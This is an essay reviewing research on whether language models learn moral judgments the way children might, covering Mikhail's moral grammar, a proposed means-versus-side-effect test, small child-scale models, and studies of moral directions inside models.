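On the 50 new dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and never improved. An and Du rescale the three theories' results to add up to one, so the scores aren't percentages of correct answers, and a moderate lead can look overwhelming. They also report the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

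The models clearly learned something that carried over to dilemmas outside the training set, but it may not have been a moral theory. The new dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same format. In the examples that An and Du print, the first option is always the more restrained one, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy or refusing to assist in a suicide. The first option was labeled the better choice on deontological grounds in 74.7% of dilemmas and on utilitarian grounds in 58.5%. A model could therefore improve a lot by learning to choose or avoid the more restrained option. Dilemmas in which the utilitarian choice is to refuse would test this.

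### Two meanings of competence

One could perhaps defend the models against many of these results by arguing that they have learned the right principles, and that the anecdotes and relabeled options only interfere with applying them. Linguists similarly argue that a speaker who stumbles over the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog still knows the grammar.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes performance from competence, but defines them differently. Joshua May, a co-author, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) that performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

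In Mikhail's sense, a competent person may often judge badly. Haas and colleagues wouldn't call a system competent if it judges by the wrong features, even if all its answers are right. If an anecdote about a bad smell changes a model's verdict, they would count that against its competence, while a defender of moral grammar could call it interference. The defender would need separate evidence of that interference, as they would for people.

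Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding. They recommend adversarial questions that models can't have seen and where guessing from surface features gives the wrong answer. The second is that many considerations affect a moral decision, and a test has to vary relevant and irrelevant ones separately. For example, it matters whether a lie to your spouse protects a surprise party, but not whether you tell it on a Monday. The third is that moral standards differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of correct answers.

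May doesn't think current models have moral competence, but thinks future ones might. Mikhail's hypothesis doesn't require moral judgments to be correct, so we can test whether models draw his distinctions by comparing their answers with people's answers to the same stories, without deciding which answers are right.

### A test in a new setting

The studies that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect used models no newer than GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A better test would use current models and vary three factors independently: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it results from an action or an omission, and whether the agent touches the victim. It would also need stories that don't resemble trolley problems and don't contain the words "means" or "side effect."

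Suppose gas is leaking into a cellar where five people are asleep. The valve will close if something heavy lands on a metal plate in the floor. Mara and Tom are on a narrow walkway above, and a fall would kill Tom. There is no time to warn anyone. The table gives eight versions of this case and the verdicts that follow from Mikhail's prohibition of battery and principle of double effect.

| What happens | Tom's fall | Verdict under Mikhail's rules |
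|---|---|---|
| Mara pushes Tom onto the plate | Means | Forbidden |
| Mara runs to push a crate onto the plate and knocks Tom off the walkway on the way | Side effect | Permissible |
| Mara presses a button that tips Tom onto the plate | Means | Forbidden |
| Mara presses a button that tips a crate onto the plate, and Tom, who is next to it, falls to the floor | Side effect | Permissible |
| Tom is backing toward Mara, who doesn't step aside; he bumps into her and falls onto the plate | Means | Permissible |
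| Tom is backing toward Mara, who doesn't step off the pedal that is lowering a crate onto the plate; he bumps into her and falls to the floor | Side effect | Permissible |
| A timer is about to tip Tom onto the plate, and Mara doesn't stop it | Means | Permissible |
| A timer is about to tip a crate onto the plate, with Tom next to it, and Mara doesn't stop it | Side effect | Permissible |

The last four verdicts follow from Mikhail's fuller definition of battery, which requires an act. Staying in place isn't an act, so there is no battery to justify. His system also contains a duty to rescue, but Mara could save Tom only by giving up the five.

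Each theory predicts a different pattern across the four pairs. Under Mikhail's rules, people and models should judge the means version more harshly in the first two pairs but not in the last two. If the principle is simply that intended harm is worse, as Cushman and Young's account suggests, they should judge the means version more harshly in all four pairs, provided that Mara leaves Tom to fall because she needs him on the plate. If Greene is right about personal force, the gap between versions should be large in the first pair and small in the other three. A judge who only counts lives would show no gap.

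Asking a model about the cellar case 400 times would show how consistent its answer is, but not whether it would give the same answer about a ship or a sawmill. The experimenters would need dozens of settings, written by people and kept offline until the test, and they should give the same stories to human participants. Half of the questions should ask whether Mara may do it and half whether it would be wrong, so that a bias toward answering "no" cancels out. Some versions should add an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the crate. Models may also refuse to choose. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which included the lever and footbridge cases, several models at first declined to endorse an action, and the researchers pressed them for a clear choice.

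After the model gives its verdict, the experimenters should ask it whether Mara tipped the walkway to make Tom fall onto the plate. A model that answers correctly and still gives the same verdict in both versions has identified the plan but doesn't apply the rule. If it answers incorrectly, its verdicts can't depend on the distinction, however closely they match people's. If its answers fit Mikhail's pattern in the cellar but not in the sawmill, it has probably learned something specific to falling off walkways.

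## What would a model's success or failure show?

Evidence about one learner applies to another only if the two start out with similar enough biases. Suppose a model passes the cellar test. In dozens of settings that are new to it, it judges harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, much as people do, and the color of the crate makes no difference. The conclusion that children could learn the distinction the same way, without an innate moral grammar, depends on that similarity. So does the reverse argument, that a model should be able to learn to judge new cases because children do so from a few years of experience.

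### From children to machines

If Mikhail is right, children can judge new cases because part of the moral grammar is innate. Their success is then poor evidence that a network that starts without that grammar could learn to do the same.

If empiricists are right, children learn to make moral judgments using memory, statistical inference and an understanding of what other people are trying to do. A machine could have all of these, so children's success would be better evidence that a machine could succeed than if children relied on an innate moral grammar. A machine might still not learn everything children do, since children also have playmates who hit back and parents whose anger upsets them. The more of children's moral judgment can be explained by general learning, the less reason there is to believe in an innate moral grammar.

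The universal moral grammar hypothesis is an awkward basis for optimism that machines can learn moral competence from finite data. If it is true, children learn with the help of innate moral principles that the machine lacks. Optimism may still be justified if the hypothesis is false, but for other reasons.

Whether a model succeeds or fails, children, with some inductive bias, still get from the data of one childhood to fairly stable moral judgments about cases that nobody around them ever discussed. This rules out the view that no finite experience could be enough to produce such judgments, but it doesn't identify the bias or show that any particular network has it.

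The bias might also be innate without being specific to morality. For example, babies may be born ready to notice what people are trying to do. A network could learn to track intentions from novels, recipes and football reports, and then use that ability to judge acts. If the bias is specific to morality, engineers might still be able to code it by hand, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did with the doctrine of double effect.

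### From machines to children

Linguists are also debating whether a model's success tells us anything about children, and their debate is more developed than the one about morality. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) takes the boldest position, arguing that these models undermine strong claims that language is innate. Language models learn to write long grammatical passages with nested clauses without being given rules of syntax, because inferring a text's hidden structure helps them predict the next word. The preprint's abstract made the broader claim that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" of innateness from generative linguistics.

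Piantadosi also considers a trained network to be a theory of language in its own right. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to distance squared. One equation can cover both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If the value of α that best fits the measurements is close to 0, the second theory is right. Training a network similarly selects one theory from a huge number, but nobody can tell which one by looking at the parameters. By this reasoning, a network that judged acts as people do would contain a theory of moral judgment. Mikhail's rules might summarize that theory well, or nothing in the network might correspond to them.

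The most common reply is that models learn from far more data than children do. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a response to Piantadosi by Kodner, Payne and Heinz, points out that young adults pass the law school admission test without having read the "trillions of sentences" used to train large models. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) draws a similar contrast between people, who learn language despite a poor stimulus, and models, which learn it because their stimulus is rich.

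*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that children hear 6 to 60 million words by age five. A model trained on a trillion words has received 20,000 times as many as a child who has heard 50 million. Its success therefore can't refute the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is about what a learner can do with a child's evidence.

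If a model fails despite plenty of text, lack of data is a less plausible explanation. In a 2024 article on language models and the poverty of the stimulus, Lan, Chemla and Katzir looked at exceptions to grammatical rules. For example, "Which letter did she leave the house after reading?" is bad, but "Which letter did she burn after reading?" is fine. Yang and colleagues report that models can learn many restrictions of this kind but were not sensitive to such exceptions. Nativists can argue that the text doesn't contain enough evidence for a learner without the right innate bias. However, the result is about particular networks, and another general learner might learn the exceptions from the same text.

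### Learning grammar from a child's share of words

Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30 or 50 million words of text, amounts closer to what a child hears. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They removed sentences that directly reveal the rules, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", which shows that English speakers don't form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. A network that still learned a rule must have relied on indirect evidence.

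The researchers then showed the networks pairs of sentences and counted an answer as correct if the network gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The table compares transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with a much simpler program based on counts of sequences of up to five words. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Violation of the rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Five-word program, 10 million words | Five-word program, 50 million words |
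|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68% | 72% | 58% | 61% |
| "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 56% | 54% | 61% | 57% |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53% | 65% | 45% | 43% |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 78% | 85% | 77% | 75% |

The transformers did better than chance on all four rules, even with 10 million words. This counts against the claim that nobody could learn such rules without innate syntax. But the five-word program did better than the transformers on questions and, with 10 million words, about as well on "wanna", so a model can get these right without any grasp of sentence structure. The results for "himself" are more convincing, because the five-word program did worse than chance there.

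Children also learn most of these rules from less language than the networks needed, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Restoring the removed sentences made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax isn't the only possible way to acquire these rules, but that learning them as efficiently as a child does probably requires an inductive bias their networks lacked.

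Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that models have learned real grammatical structure and can teach us a lot about learning, but do not replace linguistic theory. They accept that every learner needs an inductive bias.

Futrell and Mahowald think that language models change our picture of the bias a learner needs in order to generalize. Theorists used to assume that a learner could generalize well only if most hypotheses were unavailable to it, as when a grammar has only a few switches to set. Large networks are flexible enough to memorize all their training data, yet they often generalize well, apparently because they prefer simple hypotheses. In a reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that models are evidence against the view that the biases needed to learn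 language must be narrowly linguistic and absolute, but not against innate biases themselves.

A moral nativist could accept all of this. People might have innate preferences that experience can outweigh, as in Dale's Innate Biases Model, instead of Hauser's parameters, which nobody has listed. A network that learned to judge as people do would show that a learner can do so without such preferences, but it would not refute the claim that people have them.

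Networks also have built-in biases. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) cites research suggesting that a network's design makes it favor some generalizations over others, and that even its random starting values can contain a useful bias by chance. But the same kind of network can learn to write computer code, so these biases are hardly specific to moral concepts such as battery. Networks are therefore useful for testing the nativist argument, whose fourth premise says that a learner without specifically moral knowledge could not reliably find the right principle from a child's evidence. A network that found the principle from such evidence would be a counterexample to that premise.

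### What the words leave out

A transcript is a reasonable substitute for what a child experiences when learning syntax. Yang and colleagues note that blind children can learn language without visual input. But a transcript leaves out most of the evidence a child has about morality. It may contain "No! Stop that!" but not what the child was doing, who was crying or how angry the parent looked.

The moral part of a transcript is also small. Hoffman estimates that a child has received more than 45,000 reprimands by age five. If they averaged five words each, that would be about 225,000 words, less than 1% of the roughly 30 million words the child might have heard by then.

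A large model also lacks a child's experiences, but its training text can include court judgments, advice columns, philosophers' arguments about trolley problems, and novels that explain exactly why a character did something. Some of that text explicitly states the principle of double effect, which few parents state to their children.

Using this text to test the hypothesis is also a problem because people wrote it, and if Mikhail is right, their verdicts already reflect an innate grammar. A model could learn the grammar's effects from millions of human judgments, much as someone could learn the rules of chess by watching games without being able to invent it. The model's success would therefore be compatible with nativism.

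### Baby models take an ethics test

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, came closer to testing moral learning from a childhood's worth of language. They trained two small models, Bebeshka (16 million parameters) and Zlata (66 million), for a competition in which all entrants had to use the same 10 million words, mostly film subtitles and other transcribed speech.

The researchers tested the models Bebeshka and Zlata on ETHICS, a benchmark with questions about justice, duties (deontology), character (virtue), which of two situations is more pleasant (utilitarianism) and everyday right and wrong (commonsense). A virtue question might describe Jordan, who will never harm his friends, and ask whether "caring" fits him. The researchers first trained Bebeshka further on labeled examples from each part they tested it on, going through them ten times. They did not train Zlata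 this way, and gave it only 15 solved examples with each question.

| Model | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bebeshka, with further training | 64.6% | 71.4% | 74.1% | 69.0% | not tested |
| Zlata, with 15 examples | 50.7% | 49.6% | 72.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% |

Proskurina and colleagues report that their models often did better than much larger ones, but the large models were probably scored more strictly. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, is listed at only 15% to 18% on justice, deontology and virtue, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The virtue scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the right answer is "no". If four out of five suggested traits don't fit, a program that always said "no" would score 80%.

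Bebeshka's results can't show what a child could learn from 10 million words, because the extra training supplied answers to the same kind of moral question as the test. The child's success in a poverty of the stimulus argument would be unsurprising if the child had first studied similar problems with the answers marked. Bebeshka may have learned English from the 10 million words and its moral distinctions from the extra training. Proskurina and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same extra training to an identical network that hadn't been trained on the 10 million words.

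Zlata had much less training data. It scored at about chance on justice, deontology and utilitarianism, and barely better on commonsense. A model that small may not have understood the questions, so these scores don't show that the moral stimulus is poor.

### A cleaner experiment

Researchers could design a better test by adapting Yang and colleagues' method. They would need a text that describes what children do and see as well as what they hear, with scolding and praise as common as in recordings of real families. They would then remove the direct evidence for a principle. For double effect, this means any statement of the principle and any pair of similar episodes in which adults react more harshly to harm used as a means than to harm caused as a side effect. They would train one network on the reduced text and another on a text of the same length that includes the evidence at its natural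 rate.

The text should also contain no stories written by AI. Yang and colleagues included TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-generated stories. Including them is probably harmless in a test of syntax, but in a moral test they could pass on lessons from a model trained on much of the internet.

The researchers could present two versions of a story and compare the probability the network gives the sentence "That was wrong" after each, instead of training it on verdicts. They would have to keep the sentence the same, because probabilities also depend on how common the words are. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a higher probability than "The ancient crustaceans expired." The researchers should also run the test on a program that counts short word sequences, to check whether the wording gives the answer away. They should ask the network who did what,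 and for what purpose, to distinguish a moral failure from a failure to follow the story. Children should judge the same stories, since there is nothing to explain if they don't draw the distinction.

| Training text | If the model draws the distinction | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of words of human writing | A network can learn the distinction from people who may have an innate grammar | Lack of text is an unlikely cause, but the model may lack a bias or experience that people have |
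| A child's share of evidence, with direct evidence removed | Children would not need specifically moral knowledge to learn it | This network can't learn it from that evidence, but another general learner might |

Researchers could also try to teach networks a morality that no society has. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Kallini and colleagues trained models on altered versions of English with rules that no human language is thought to have. Every altered version was harder for the models to learn than real English, so they had a bias toward languages like ours. The equivalent for morality would be a text in which adults consistently treat harm caused as a side effect as worse than harm used as a means. If a network learned this as easily as the usual pattern, it would have no bias toward the human distinction, and whatever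 it learned from ordinary text would be due to the text.

If a universal moral grammar includes double effect, children should struggle to learn the reversed rule. Raising a child on that rule would be wrong, but made-up rules like the ones Nichols and colleagues used could provide a partial test. The test would have to involve children, because adults can learn a great deal by deliberate effort. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, for example, people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language.

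### Looking for a grammar inside the model

Researchers can look inside a model instead of inferring its rules from its answers. At each stage of processing a sentence, the model represents it as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for sentences about harm tend to lie to one side of those for similar sentences without harm, then a direction in that space corresponds to harm.

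*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) looked for six such directions in three open models with between 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each category, a simple classifier learned to separate 32 morally charged sentences from neutral sentences on the same topic.

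The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six nonmoral directions such as tense and topic. So the model has more than a single detector for moral content, but its moral categories have something in common. That might just be emotion, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson mentions this possibility but does not rule it out.

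The study also found directions for dilemmas, such as one where a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. If the model built dilemmas out of simpler moral concepts, the direction for the nurse's dilemma should combine the directions for care and authority. About 12% of a typical dilemma's direction came from its two categories, compared with 4% from unrelated categories. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, but also found signs that it reflects the style of the text, since the dilemmas read like stories and the other sentences read like statements.

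These categories are quite different from the parts of Mikhail's grammar. Bystander and Footbridge both involve harm, so a direction for harm alone would not lead a model to judge them differently. A moral grammar must also represent who did what to whom and why. A better starting point would be Hauser's pair of cases, in which a mother hits her child and a child hits his mother.

A direction can also exist without affecting what the model does. In preliminary checks, Reblitz-Richardson removed or strengthened the moral directions, and this changed how the model continued a text. But the study did not compare this with the effect of altering a random direction, so the changes may have had little to do with morality.

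### Bad deeds and bad grammar

In *Value Entanglement* (February 2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya provide stronger evidence that models use a moral direction. They tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices. They took 17 sentences about good, bad and neutral acts and wrote some versions with different numbers of grammatical errors, and others in which the narrator noticed a cheap or expensive object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch. People's ratings of the sentences' grammar and morality were almost independent, with a correlation of 0.05.

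Many models didn't keep morality and grammar separate. The correlation between their ratings of the two was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence is grammatical. The commercial models kept grammar separate, but in some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, morality still influenced estimates of an object's value.

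Cho and colleagues then reversed the moral direction inside Qwen while it gave its ratings. The correlation between its moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more like people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Two other open models showed a similar pattern. Reversing the direction had no such effect on judgments of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, so the model was using moral information when it rated grammar and prices.

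This is nearly the opposite of what linguists expect in people, who recognize "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as good English whatever they think of its content. A nativist could take this result as a sign that the models lack the separate faculties people have and would reach human-like verdicts in a different way. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes partly from the many uses of the word "good" in the training text. Grammar and price affected the models' moral judgments much less than morality affected their judgments of grammar and price.

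Cho and colleagues altered a direction that runs from wrong to right, so it represents something like the verdict. Mikhail's theory is mainly about the steps before the verdict, in which a person distinguishes means from side effects. Neither study looked for a representation of this distinction or tested whether altering it changes the model's judgment.

Such a test could begin with stories that have nothing to do with morality. In one, Dana opens a gate to let the dog out. In another, she opens it to fetch the newspaper, and the dog gets out. Researchers would measure how the model's internal state differs between an intended result and a side effect. Then, while the model reads that Mara tipped Tom onto the plate, they would change its state from "means" to "side effect" without changing the story. If the model uses this distinction, it should become more likely to judge the act permissible.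 Changing the state by the same amount in a random direction should not have this effect.

The researchers could also ask the "in order to" questions here. If the model works as Mikhail thinks people do, changing "means" to "side effect" should also make it answer no when asked whether Mara tipped the walkway in order to make Tom fall onto the plate. Changing the direction from wrong to right should change the verdict but not that answer. The researchers should then try the change from "means" to "side effect" in the version where a timer is about to tip Tom onto the plate and Mara doesn't stop it. Mikhail's prohibition of battery doesn't apply there, so the verdict should stay the same. If the verdict changes there too, the model is probably following the simpler principle that intended harm is worse.

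Even if a large model passed all of these tests, it might have learned the structure from text written by people who were born with it. To find out whether children need to be born with it, researchers would have to look for the same structure in a network trained on no more evidence than a child gets.
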